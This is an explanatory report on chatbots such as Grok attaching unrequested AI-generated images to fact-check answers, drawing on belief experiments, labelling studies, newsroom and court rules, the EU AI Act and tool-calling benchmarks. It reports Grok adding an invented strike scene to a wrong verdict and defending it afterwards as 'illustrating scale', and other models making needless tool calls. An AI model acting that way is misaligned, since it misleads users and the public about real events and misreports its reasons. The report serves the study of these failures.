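Grok's rule against presenting incorrect information in an image is nearly impossible to follow when generating a scene of an unverified missile strike. A written answer can leave open how many buildings were hit, but a realistic picture has to show a specific number, with a particular amount of smoke on a particular street, and the image model makes up whatever the prompt leaves out. If the verdict is wrong, as it was in Hagin's case, the picture adds invented detail to the error.

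Most of the arguments for letting assistants add visuals unasked don't depend on generated scenes. An assistant can offer a map, an annotated copy of the user's own picture, or a photo from a named source. The leaked Grok 4.3 prompt takes roughly this approach, encouraging found images and reserving generated ones for requests. Found images can also mislead, since Grok has repeatedly matched war footage to the wrong city or year, but a reader can at least trace a photo to its source.

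### Whether models follow the rules

A written rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a document about "intended model behavior". In early 2026, months after OpenAI added its principle about agreed scope, GPT-5.2 still made needless images in Cursor, though Cursor's own instructions may have contributed.

Nie and colleagues measured a similar gap in Meta's characters. Testers mildly challenged the characters in conversation, and another language model judged whether the replies broke the character's instructions. The violation rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of tests, it was still about 16% in version 15. A model can therefore break written instructions fairly often even after a lot of training. These instructions concerned personality, tone and topics, so the rate for a rule about images may differ.

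Meta trained implicit generation into its model, so the tendency to add pictures could persist even under a system prompt that never mentions them. The reply bot's exact prompt from March 2026 would therefore not be enough to establish why Grok sent Hagin a picture. Someone with access to that version of Grok would also have to run ablations, as xAI did after the offensive posts.

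## Experiments on how images change what readers believe

To study how a picture like the one Tal Hagin received affects readers, researchers need only volunteers and some claims for them to judge, not access to Grok. Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind, but mostly with ordinary photographs and short factual claims, so applying the results to generated images in fact-checks requires some care.

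### Photos that prove nothing

A non-probative photo is related to a claim but gives no evidence about whether the claim is true. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012), Newman, Garry and colleagues showed 92 students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half of them with a photo of the person at work. For each name, half the students had three seconds to judge the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other half had three seconds to judge "This famous person is dead". Photos made the students more inclined to answer "true" whichever claim they were judging. A photo of a politician at a podium might reasonably be taken as a sign that the politician is alive, but it can't also be evidence that the politician is dead.

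The researchers measured this inclination with a statistic called response bias,

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where *H* is the share of true claims that a person calls true, *F* is the share of false claims that the person calls true, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A negative *c* means that the person leans toward "true". The statistic separates this leaning from the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

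Photos accounted for 5% of the relevant variation in the first experiment (a partial eta squared of 0.05) and 19% in a repeat with 48 Canadian students. They accounted for 9% in another experiment, in which 70 students judged trivia such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", with or without a photo of macadamia nuts. The effect was clear for unfamiliar celebrities and difficult trivia, but not statistically significant for familiar celebrities and easy trivia. However, the difference in effect between the unfamiliar or difficult items and the others was significant in only one of these three experiments.

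The researchers tested 54 more students, comparing photos with short verbal descriptions of them, which listed details such as hair, occupation and a podium. The descriptions had about the same effect as the photos. So the effect doesn't depend on people trusting photographs, and a chatbot that described an invented scene in words might produce some of it too. The effect also lasts longer than the few seconds it takes to answer, according to *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013).

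### When the effect shrinks or reverses

*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight more experiments. Seven of them, all online, varied which photos each participant saw. Positive numbers in the table mean that photos moved people toward "true" on the bias scale, compared with no photo.

| What each participant saw | Participants per experiment | Related photos | Unrelated photos |
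|---|---|---|---|
| A mix of related photos, unrelated photos and no photos | 208, 204, 216 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| One kind of photo on half the claims, none on the rest | 196, 185 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| The same condition for every claim | 301, 301 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

A shift of 0.16 would raise the share of claims someone accepts from 50% to about 56%. In the remaining experiment, 65 British students rated false claims on a nine-point scale, and the average rating was 5.25 with a related photo and 5.06 without one. Across the six experiments in which related photos raised belief, the effects were small to moderate, ranging from 0.13 to 0.44 standard deviations. The smallest just missed statistical significance.

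The effect disappeared when participants saw every claim in the same format. Newman and colleagues' explanation is that a photo makes a claim easier to picture than the claims around it, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. When all the claims share a format, none seems unusually easy to picture. Someone scrolling through replies on X sees many without pictures, much like participants in the experiments that mixed formats. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question may be closer to the situation in the last row of the table.

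Another explanation is that people treat any related photo as weak evidence. *When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) separated the two explanations with comparisons, such as a prediction that shrimp would rise in price more than roses. If photos serve as evidence, a picture of either product should make the prediction more believable. If photos work by making a claim easier to process, a picture of shrimp should make it more believable, because readers think about shrimp first, and a picture of roses should make it less believable.

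The results of two experiments, with 1,200 people in total, fitted the second account. In the first experiment, photos of the product named first in a claim raised acceptance from 53.1% to 57.7%. Across both experiments, these photos raised belief only when that product was otherwise hard to visualize, and photos of the product named second lowered belief only when the first product was easy to visualize. A related picture can therefore make a claim less convincing. But participants were guessing about future prices, which no photo could settle. A realistic picture of a missile strike looks like direct evidence of the disputed event, so both processes could be at work.

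Other results link pictures to lower belief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news, found that participants were more sceptical in studies that showed headlines with pictures than in studies that showed headlines alone, though they were about equally able to tell true from false. The studies also differed in other ways. The photo effect depends on a contrast between items with and without pictures, which would have been missing if most studies used one format throughout. This could explain why belief was no higher in the studies with pictures, but it doesn't explain why it was lower.

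Newman and colleagues cited an earlier finding that a brain image made the reasoning in a neuroscience article seem better. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* notes that a large replication found little or no evidence of this. The effect of photos on belief in trivia claims has a much better replication record.

### Generated scenes and corrections

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, tested images closer to those a chatbot might produce. They showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with photorealistic images made in Midjourney and 20 true headlines with real photos, all unlabelled. Participants rated how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for its headline, and later rated how much they believed the headline. On scales from 0 to 10, belief in false headlines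 was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence.

These are correlations. A person who already finds a headline plausible may rate its picture as better evidence. The experiment also had no headlines without pictures for comparison, so it can't show how much the images increased belief.

The participants then learned which headlines were false. Average belief in the false ones fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and people who had found an image realistic were about as easy to correct as anyone else. This suggests that debunking can still work after people have seen a misleading image. But these corrections were plain text without the images, whereas a fact-checking answer with a generated image includes the image in the correction.

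*Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* (Whitehead, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on pictures inside corrections. In a typical correction, participants read that encephalitis is an inflammation of the brain, not the liver. Some saw a picture of a liver with the correction and others saw a picture of a brain, sometimes marked with a red X or a green tick. The researchers measured changes in belief on a seven-point scale.

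In the first experiment, with 227 people, belief in the misconceptions fell by 2.55 points after text alone, 2.56 after text with a picture of the misconception, and 2.52 when the picture also had a red X. Pictures also neither helped nor hurt in the later experiments, the largest of which had 640 people. Those experiments delayed the final test by one or two weeks, measured belief in the correct answer, or added false claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

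These experiments are the best evidence against worrying about images in fact-checks. Each participant saw some corrections with pictures and some without. Photos had made trivia seem truer under the same design, so the design doesn't explain why these experiments found no effect. Most of them aimed to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations and could have missed smaller ones, although the results were consistent.

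The most likely reason for the difference is that these participants had just read a clear and correct explanation, so a drawing of a liver added nothing, while people judging obscure trivia had little besides the picture to go on. If so, a picture should matter most when the verdict is vague, hard to follow or hard to believe, as verdicts on war footage often are. These experiments also tested only accurate corrections, so they don't show how a supporting picture affects belief in a wrong one, such as Grok's answer to Hagin.

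### Remembering the wrong picture

A picture can also change what people remember of something they have already seen. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes older experiments in which researchers altered photographs by hand. In one, half the participants came to wholly or partly remember a childhood event after seeing a fake photo of it and trying to imagine it over three interviews. Pataranutaporn and colleagues wanted to know whether AI editing could have a similar effect without an interviewer.

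Two hundred Americans looked at 24 photographs for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next they saw a second set, which differed between four groups of 50, and answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether they remembered seeing a military presence. Twelve of the photographs stayed unedited in every group as a check. The results for the other 12 were as follows.

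| Second set | False memories out of 12 | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| The original photographs again (control) | 2.27 | 1 |
| AI-generated videos of the originals | 2.84 | 1.25 times |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.77 | 1.67 times |
| AI-generated videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 | 2.05 times |

People in the last group were also more confident in their false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 in the control group. Among the edited still photographs, those with changes to people misled participants most often, producing false memories 42% of the time, compared with 19% in the control group.

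The control group saw the correct pictures twice, which probably improved their memory. Some of the gap may come from better recall in that group rather than worse recall in the others. A fifth group that saw no second set would have shown how much of the gap this explains. The test also came within minutes, so it doesn't show how long the false memories last.

A user who asks about a video has usually watched it, so they see any picture in the reply after the original, which is also when the edited photographs were shown in the experiment. The experiment is most relevant when an image model redraws the user's frame to add a circle or an arrow and also changes something else. An invented scene looks less like the original, so people may find it easier to avoid confusing the two.

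Every participant saw a label reading "AI-enhanced image" on the second set and knew beforehand that it would contain filtered versions. The label did not prevent false memories, but the experiment can't show whether it reduced them, because no group saw the same pictures without a label. "Enhanced" is also a weak warning, since it suggests a sharper picture rather than an added soldier.

### What a label changes

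Whether a label removes an image's effect on belief depends on three measurements. Let B₀ be a reader's average belief in a false claim after seeing text alone, B_u the belief with an unlabelled generated image, and B_l the belief with a labelled one. If the image raises belief at all, the share of the effect that the label removes is

(B_u − B_l) / (B_u − B₀).

In the largest experiments, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images, either unlabeled or with one of several labels. On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other.

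A plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. Nobody saw the claim without an image, so it is unclear how much the image itself raised belief. If it raised belief by 0.14 standard deviations, the plain label would have removed all of the effect. If it raised belief by 0.4, the label would have removed about a third.

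AI labels also affect posts that aren't misleading. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people using true and false claims paired with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, but they also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim. In a fact-check, a labelled illustration could therefore make a correct verdict less convincing. An old war photo that the assistant had matched to the wrong city would carry no label, which might make it more credible.

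People can also believe a warning that something is fake and still be influenced by it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants in three experiments (175, 275 and 223 people) a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The video continued to influence participants even when they had been warned beforehand that it was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that giving people other reasons to distrust the witness in the video did not make such a warning more effective.

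PsyPost describes a similar split in an experiment with deepfakes of politicians. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to think the footage was real but did not undo the damage to the politicians' reputations, although the bad feeling largely faded within a week. Videos of a person speaking probably affect viewers more than a still picture of a damaged street, so these results may overstate the problem for still images.

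Findings on trust in whoever supplied the image are mixed. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment on AI-generated video with 617 people, in which labels made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust. In news, according to a review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), generated images lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs. Readers reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. The privacy reason doesn't apply when a chatbot invents a picture of a missile strike. In research described in the same review, detailed disclosures about AI in news led people to check sources more but lowered the trust they reported.

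Current evidence suggests that a label lowers trust and also makes people somewhat less likely to believe the claim, but there is no good estimate of how much of the image's effect remains. Readers told only that a picture is AI-generated are about as willing to share it as readers who see no label. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain label changed willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

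### When the picture leaves the reply

Anyone who sees a picture under a post on X can save it and repost it without the verdict. Newman and Schwarz note in *Misinformed by images* that messages with images get more attention and reach more people, so the picture may well spread further than the text that explained it. If Grok correctly judged that a strike was invented but illustrated its answer with a picture of the strike, the picture on its own would support the false claim.

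Labels are easily lost when someone copies a picture, because a caption in the reply stays behind. Some developers use the C2PA standard to attach a signed record of how an image was made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes this record, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it out.

Someone who then sees the picture may ask a chatbot whether it is real. In November 2025 the news agency AFP reported two cases in which the chatbot's answer was wrong. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. People looking for Co asked Google's AI mode about the picture, and it wrongly identified it as authentic. AFP traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator.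 The developer added "AI generated" to the post after seeing how widely people had shared the picture, which received over a million views.

The other picture supposedly showed a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. AFP found that someone had made it with Gemini, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine photo of the protest. Two pictures can't establish an error rate, and developers may have improved their chatbots since. Still, they show that a chatbot can't be relied on to recognise pictures made with its own developer's tools.

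People had made both pictures on purpose, and neither came from a verification answer. There is no documented case of a chatbot illustrating a fact-check and that chatbot or another later accepting the illustration as a photograph. Each step has happened separately, however, and an unrequested image that looks like war footage would be a good candidate for both.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have put generated images in a chatbot's fact-checking answers and measured what readers then believed. The closest study, by Whitehead and colleagues, used simple illustrations and corrections that were always right, and it did not involve a chatbot.

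An experiment to fill the gap could start with posts about past wars and disasters, half of which fact-checkers have confirmed and half of which they have debunked. For each post, the researchers would write one right and one wrong verdict of similar length and tone. Each verdict would come in four versions, making eight answers per post.

| Version of the answer | What it adds to the comparison |
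|---|---|
| Text only | The baseline, B₀ |
| Text with a retrieved photo | The effect of having any realistic picture |
| Text with a labelled generated image | What remains after a warning, B_l |
| Text with an unlabelled generated image | The full effect of the generated image, B_u |

Each participant would see one answer per post and all eight kinds of answer over the session. Because the effect of a photo can depend on contrast with other answers, a separate group should see one answer each, like a user with a single question. Participants would rate their belief in the post before and after reading the answer, then say whether they thought the picture was a recording of the event and whether they would share it. A week later, they would answer questions about details that appeared only in the generated picture.

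Using both right and wrong verdicts matters because a picture might simply make any verdict more convincing. Suppose it raises the share of readers who reach the right conclusion by *g* when the verdict is right and lowers it by *h* when the verdict is wrong. If a share *w* of verdicts are wrong, the overall change is

(1 − w)g − wh.

If *g* and *h* are equal, pictures would help on balance whenever the chatbot is right more than half the time. That would be a good reason to illustrate answers, though readers would also find it harder to notice the chatbot's mistakes. The balance could be quite different for false posts, because a picture of the supposed event works against a correct verdict. The researchers should therefore analyse true and false posts separately.

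The sample would have to be fairly large. Whitehead and colleagues calculated that about 200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations when each person sees every condition. If a label removed half of such an effect, detecting the remaining 0.1 would take about four times as many people. The group in which each person sees only one answer would need to be larger still.

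A follow-up could show new participants the generated pictures without a verdict, caption or label and ask what the pictures depict. Comparing their answers with those of people who saw the full replies would measure how much the surrounding text had protected readers from being misled.

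## When a verification answer may contain a generated image

News agencies and courts had rules for when an illustration may accompany a factual claim long before chatbots could add one unasked. Those rules were written for pictures that a person looks at before the audience does, so they need some adjustment for an assistant that generates and publishes an image in one step.

### Newsroom rules

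News agencies have the strictest rules, because other outlets publish their pictures as records of events. Reuters editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni told a London conference in March 2026, "We do not generate any visuals, video, or pictures from AI" (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*). Reuters does use AI to draft headlines and short news items from company press releases, and a person then checks the drafts.

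The German agency dpa (2026) bans AI-generated and AI-manipulated photos and videos from its visual news and holds regular suppliers to the same rule by contract. It makes an exception when a fake from elsewhere is itself the story, and may then show the fake with a disclaimer. Fact-checkers need this exception because they often have to show readers the picture they are debunking, but it doesn't cover new pictures they make themselves.

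The Associated Press adopted a similar rule and exception in 2023, as Bauder (2023) reported. Gizmodo quoted the agency as aiming to avoid generated images that are "false depictions of reality". AP revised its AI guidelines in July 2026, and the wording on images may have changed. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists permitted uses such as translation and transcription but doesn't mention images.

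The BBC relies more on labels. In *Q&A with Peter Archer* (Borchardt, 2025), Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, said internal guidance was against using generative AI to directly create news, current affairs or factual content. Where the BBC does use AI, it adds a label if "there is any risk that the audience might be materially misled". Its updated guidance, which IBC quotes, also suggests telling the audience how and why it used AI.

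There seems to be no equivalent rule specifically for fact-checking networks. The closest is a template policy for newsrooms from Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that runs the International Fact-Checking Network. The template allows AI images of things "not otherwise possible to photograph", provided that editors review them and add labels explaining how and why they were made. That exception makes sense for the inside of a cell, but it would be a poor reason to generate an image of a missile strike that nobody happened to photograph.

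Grok's reply to Tal Hagin would have violated all of these policies, if only because no editor saw the image before it was posted. dpa also considers AI tools unsuitable for the final verification of facts, so it would have objected to Grok's verdict too.

The agencies are cautious because of how they check pictures. Reuters (2026) describes a team that goes through hundreds of photos and videos a day and might publish a dozen. The journalists try to find whoever took the picture, read any metadata, and compare the scene with satellite images, weather reports and other eyewitness footage. They can also estimate the time of day from the direction of the shadows. None of this works on a generated scene, because it has no photographer and its shadows were not cast by real light.

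### Illustrations in court

US federal courts have had a written rule on illustrative aids since December 2024 (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025, *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*). Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers aids such as diagrams, charts and computer simulations, which lawyers use to help a judge or jury understand the evidence or an argument. Evidence, which lawyers offer to prove a disputed fact, has to pass stricter tests, such as the rule against hearsay, and jurors can usually take it with them when they deliberate.

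The rule's text and the drafting committee's notes, both in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, set these conditions for an aid:

- The judge may allow it unless dangers such as misleading the jury or unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its help with understanding.
- It stays out of the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause.
- It goes into the trial record when practicable.
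- The opposing side can ask the judge to tell the jury that the aid has a limited purpose.

The committee singled out the danger that an aid "might appear to be substantive evidence of a disputed event". This is also the main danger of a generated picture in a fact-check.

The jury-room condition applies well here. The committee worried that jurors might misinterpret an aid without its accompanying testimony, and people who see a reposted picture without Grok's text are in much the same position. However, nobody can stop a picture on X from spreading without its text the way a judge can keep a chart out of the jury room.

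Other parts of the analogy are weaker. An early draft of Rule 107 required lawyers to give advance notice of their aids. The committee dropped this requirement partly because lawyers create some aids on the fly, according to minutes from U.S. Courts. An assistant also creates images on the fly, but in a courtroom a judge can exclude an aid and the opposing lawyer can object to it. These safeguards also make it reasonable for Rule 107 to allow an aid that does slightly more harm than good. An assistant has no such safeguards, so it should leave a picture out unless the benefit clearly exceeds the risk.

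### Did the image illustrate scale?

The Irish Times quoted Grok's defence that generating an image "was to illustrate scale, clearly contextual". Even if that was the real reason, it doesn't justify the image.

An image meant to illustrate scale needs sound evidence of a size, such as the number of missiles or the width of a crater. Grok had no such evidence because it had put the video in the wrong place and on the wrong date, so any size it took from the video would have belonged to a different event.

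The picture's purpose wasn't "clearly contextual" either, since Grok explained it only after Hagin objected. A judge can explain an aid's limited purpose to every juror, but most people scrolling past a reply on X would see the picture without reading the later argument about it.

Even with good figures, a realistic picture would show scale poorly because it shows one view of one street, and readers can't easily judge distances in it. A map of confirmed impact sites or a bar chart comparing two attacks would be much clearer, and readers could check the numbers.

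### Diagrams, reconstructions and scenes

There is a strong case for illustrating some fact-checks, which a text-only rule would prevent. Suppose the shadows in a video point the wrong way for the time its poster claims. A paragraph about compass bearings and the angle of the sun is hard to follow, but a simple plan of the street with the camera and the sun marked on it makes the problem obvious. Investigators can do more with a reconstruction. By placing several cameras in a model of the same street, they might show that two clips record one explosion from different sides, not two separate attacks.

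These illustrations are useful because a reader can trace each part to a source. They can also show where the evidence runs out, with a dashed line for a missile's possible path or a blank where nobody knows what stood there. (A generated diagram can still contain mistakes, so code should plot any facts that matter.)

A realistic scene of the disputed event causes problems whatever the verdict. If the event didn't happen, the picture illustrates the false claim. If nobody knows yet, the picture suggests that it did. Even if the event happened, the picture's details are invented. For example, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and social media users circulated AI-generated images of him in handcuffs. Reuters describes this as "a false image of a real event".

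Someone who asks whether a video is real is looking for evidence, and is likely to treat a realistic picture in the answer as evidence, even if it is labelled as generated. Documentary re-enactments are different because viewers generally know that the format includes them.

### Labelling duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires labels on many AI-generated images. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, which use a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

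| Duty | Who has it | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Mark generated images so that software can detect them | Provider | August 2, 2026 for new systems, December 2, 2026 for those already on the market |
| Visibly label deepfakes, at the latest when someone first sees them | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |

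An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 gave older systems the extra four months, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The same regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later but left the other transparency dates unchanged. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It includes any generated image that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented missile strike can qualify. The deployer doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, so wanting to illustrate scale would be no defence. Artistic and satirical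 works can carry a less intrusive label, but the ordinary labelling rule applies to a picture that is both creative and informative.

OpenAI attaches C2PA records to images from ChatGPT Images 2.5 and embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID. Both help with the provider's duty to make images detectable, but hidden marks do not satisfy the deployer's duty. A deepfake would still need a label that people can see without special tools.

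The Commission's examples of pictures that are not deepfakes fit the distinction between diagrams and scenes fairly well. They include a cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event, and an animation of retreating glaciers behind a television presenter.

It is less clear who has to label a picture that a chatbot adds unasked. Private users are exempt from the deployer's duty, even if they post deepfakes on social media. But a company can be both provider and deployer if it uses its own system to make deepfakes. When a company's bot posts an unrequested picture from the company's account, the company looks like the deployer, since nobody else decided to use the system that way. This reading of the guidelines is plausible but not settled.

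The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers don't have to label content from before August 2, 2026 retroactively, so the duty would not cover Hagin's image. Article 50 also doesn't prohibit unrequested images, so a company could attach a labelled picture of a strike that never happened to a wrong verdict and still meet its labelling duty.

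### Why content filters are not enough

Image generators already refuse many requests. OpenAI tested the filters for ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce prohibited pictures. With one of the two new models, 1.09% of the prompts led to a prohibited picture that the filters would have let through. The figure for the previous version was 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test categories included sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and politics, but none covered pictures that are harmless in themselves and misleading as a reply.

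Some misleading pictures would break OpenAI's existing rules, which prohibit convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events. The filters might therefore stop a picture of missiles hitting a recognizable Tel Aviv. But they might allow one if the language model's prompt asks for "smoke over damaged apartment blocks at dusk" and names no city. That picture could be used on a novel's cover, but in an answer to "is this video real?" it would look like footage of the strike.

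A filter that checks only the prompt and the pictures can't distinguish these two cases if both conversations produce the same prompt and picture. It must either let the misleading reply through or block the book cover. OpenAI trains its safety monitor to reason about the intent of a prompt, but when the language model has written the prompt, the user's question may not appear in it.

Context-sensitive refusal means declining to generate an image because of the purpose of the conversation, though the same image would be allowed elsewhere. It needs the conversation as a third input. The language model already has this when it decides whether to call the image tool, so it can refuse at that point. (Developers can also enforce the refusal outside the model.)

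Social media companies have a similar problem with pictures that are usually acceptable but mislead because of what people say about them. The Irish Times describes a Facebook or Instagram post that presented pictures of damaged buildings as live footage from Haifa. Meta left the post up without a high-risk AI label, saying the post did not "directly contribute to the risk of imminent physical harm". The company's oversight board overturned that decision.

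With context-sensitive refusal, the assistant may fail to recognize a verification question or refuse a diagram that would have helped. Users can also ask for the same picture in a new conversation, but this matters less because the aim is only to keep the picture out of an answer that would make it look like evidence.

### How sure the assistant should be

An assistant often has to guess whether a user wants a picture. Let *p* be the probability that the user does, C_u the cost of an unrequested image and C_m the cost of a missed request. By the same reasoning that separated pirate characters from fact-checks earlier, the assistant should generate the image only if

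p > C_u / (C_u + C_m).

If the assistant misses a request for a picture, the user can usually fix the problem with one more message, so let that loss be 1. An unrequested picture of a missile strike might leave the user with a false belief about a war, so let that loss be 20. Generating a picture then has the lower expected loss only if the probability that the user wants one is above 20/21, or about 95%. If the user is equally likely to want a picture or not, generating one has an expected loss of 10, compared with 0.5 for answering in text.

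The figure of 20 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The earlier ratio of 10 gave a threshold of about 91%, and doubling the figure to 40 raises the threshold only to about 98%. Hardly anyone who asks "is this real?" wants a generated picture, so the assistant should wait for an explicit request.

A request still doesn't make a misleading image acceptable. Let *H* be the expected harm to other people who mistake the picture for footage. They suffer this harm whether or not the user wanted the picture, so it adds *H* to the cost of generating in both cases. The condition becomes

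p > (C_u + H) / (C_u + C_m).

If *H* is larger than C_m, the right side is greater than 1, and even complete certainty that the user wants the picture isn't enough to justify including it. This can easily happen when a reply is public. Suppose 1,000 people see the reply, 1% of them mistake the picture for footage, and each mistake does a fifth as much harm as a missed request. Then *H* is twice C_m.

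### Five sample requests

A reasonable rule is that an assistant may put a generated image in a verification answer only if the image is not a realistic scene of the disputed event, the user has asked for it or almost certainly wants it, and it is visibly labeled as AI-generated. The label should be on the image itself because people often copy a picture without its caption.

| Request | What the assistant should do | Why |
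|---|---|---|
| "Is this video of a strike on Tel Aviv real?" | Answer in text and link to sources | The user wants evidence and hasn't asked for a picture |
| "How big was this attack compared with the last one?" | Plot sourced figures with code, or say that there are none | A chart shows scale without inventing a scene |
| "What looks fake in this photo?" | Use code to circle the suspicious parts on a copy | An image model might alter the details it is supposed to mark |
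| "Draw a diagram of how shadows reveal the time of day" | Generate it, with a label | The request is explicit and the diagram shows no disputed event |
| "Make a realistic reconstruction of the strike in this video" | Decline the realistic scene and offer a schematic of the confirmed facts | The user clearly wants a picture, but others could mistake a realistic one for footage |

The reconstruction is the hardest of the five cases because refusing it means overriding a clear request. If investigators have confirmed the street and the point of impact but not the number of missiles, the assistant could draw a plan of the street, mark the impact, cite the investigators and add the label "number of missiles unknown". This gives the user most of what a reconstruction can honestly provide. If investigators have confirmed nothing, the assistant should explain in text that there is nothing to reconstruct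 yet.

The user might reply that the scene is concept art for a film. In a private chat, the assistant could reasonably believe this and generate a labelled picture, since the conversation is no longer about whether the video is real. In a public thread under the disputed video, the assistant should still offer only the schematic, because people scrolling past won't know about the film.

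## Controlled tests of needless tool calls

An assistant can keep AI-generated images out of its fact-checks only if it can leave an available tool unused. Researchers have tested this ability in language models with search engines, calculators and other common tools, where it is fairly easy to tell whether a call would help.

### Tests in which the right choice is not to call

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present the standard test of tool calling in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. They built it from functions and prompts that experts wrote or users contributed. In most categories, at least one available function can do what the user wants, and software checks whether the model calls the right one with the right arguments. In the irrelevance categories, no available function can help with the request. The model passes if it explains that the tools don't fit or just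 answers in text, and fails if it makes a call.

In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wanted the area of a triangle when the only available tool calculated body mass index. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, called the tool anyway and entered the triangle's height as a person's height.

A model that can't call tools gets a perfect irrelevance score. In *ToLeaP* (2025), the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% in every category that required a call and 100% on irrelevance. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) recommends treating such scores as outliers. An irrelevance score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for calls the model should have made. Similarly, an assistant that never drew anything would produce no unrequested images.

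BFCL's irrelevance test records only whether the model made a call. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also tests what the model does instead. Each question has four possible responses.

| Response | When it is correct | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | A tool fits and the user has given every required detail | 1,295 |
| Ask a follow-up question | A tool fits but a required detail is missing | 1,062 |
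| Say that it can't answer | No available tool can answer the question | 1,295 |
| Answer directly in text | Never | 0 |

The researchers started with user-contributed BFCL questions. They had a language model pick out those that nobody could answer without a tool, for example because the answer was in a private database. The model then wrote two variants of each question, one with a required detail removed and one that asked for something related that the tool couldn't provide. In one example, the tool can look up student records but the user wants grades. The researchers checked a sample of the questions by hand and judged 92% to be of good quality.

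A direct answer is always wrong in When2Call because the model would have to make it up. This catches invented answers well, but the benchmark has no questions about the situation that matters most for fact-checks. Once an assistant has searched for the origin of a war video, it should answer in text and not call the image generator, even though the call would run without error.

The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. In 2025, GPT-4-Turbo avoided a useless call in 35.6% of BFCL's irrelevance questions, compared with 83.8% for GPT-4o. On a 300-question sample of When2Call, GPT-4-Turbo scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, at 64.3% to 61.3%. Ross and colleagues found that some models often correctly made no tool call but chose the wrong kind of text reply, so a low When2Call score does not always indicate over-calling.

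### How often models call useless tools

In tests published in April 2026, Zeng and colleagues found that leading models called a useless tool on an average of 19.8% of BFCL's irrelevance questions, while open models did so on 37.5%. The leading models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are no longer their developers' newest, so current models may do better.

Scores vary widely between models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares several open models on an older version of BFCL, and their scores on one irrelevance category range from 36.3% to 94.2%. At least one open model therefore scored higher than the average leading model tested by Zeng and colleagues, although the versions of the benchmark may not be fully comparable.

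The 20% figure also applies only when every available tool is useless, so it doesn't mean that one in five ordinary answers contains a needless call. An assistant checking a video normally has a useful search tool as well as a useless image generator. A model prone to calling tools might call only the search tool, or it might call both, and the irrelevance score can't distinguish these cases.

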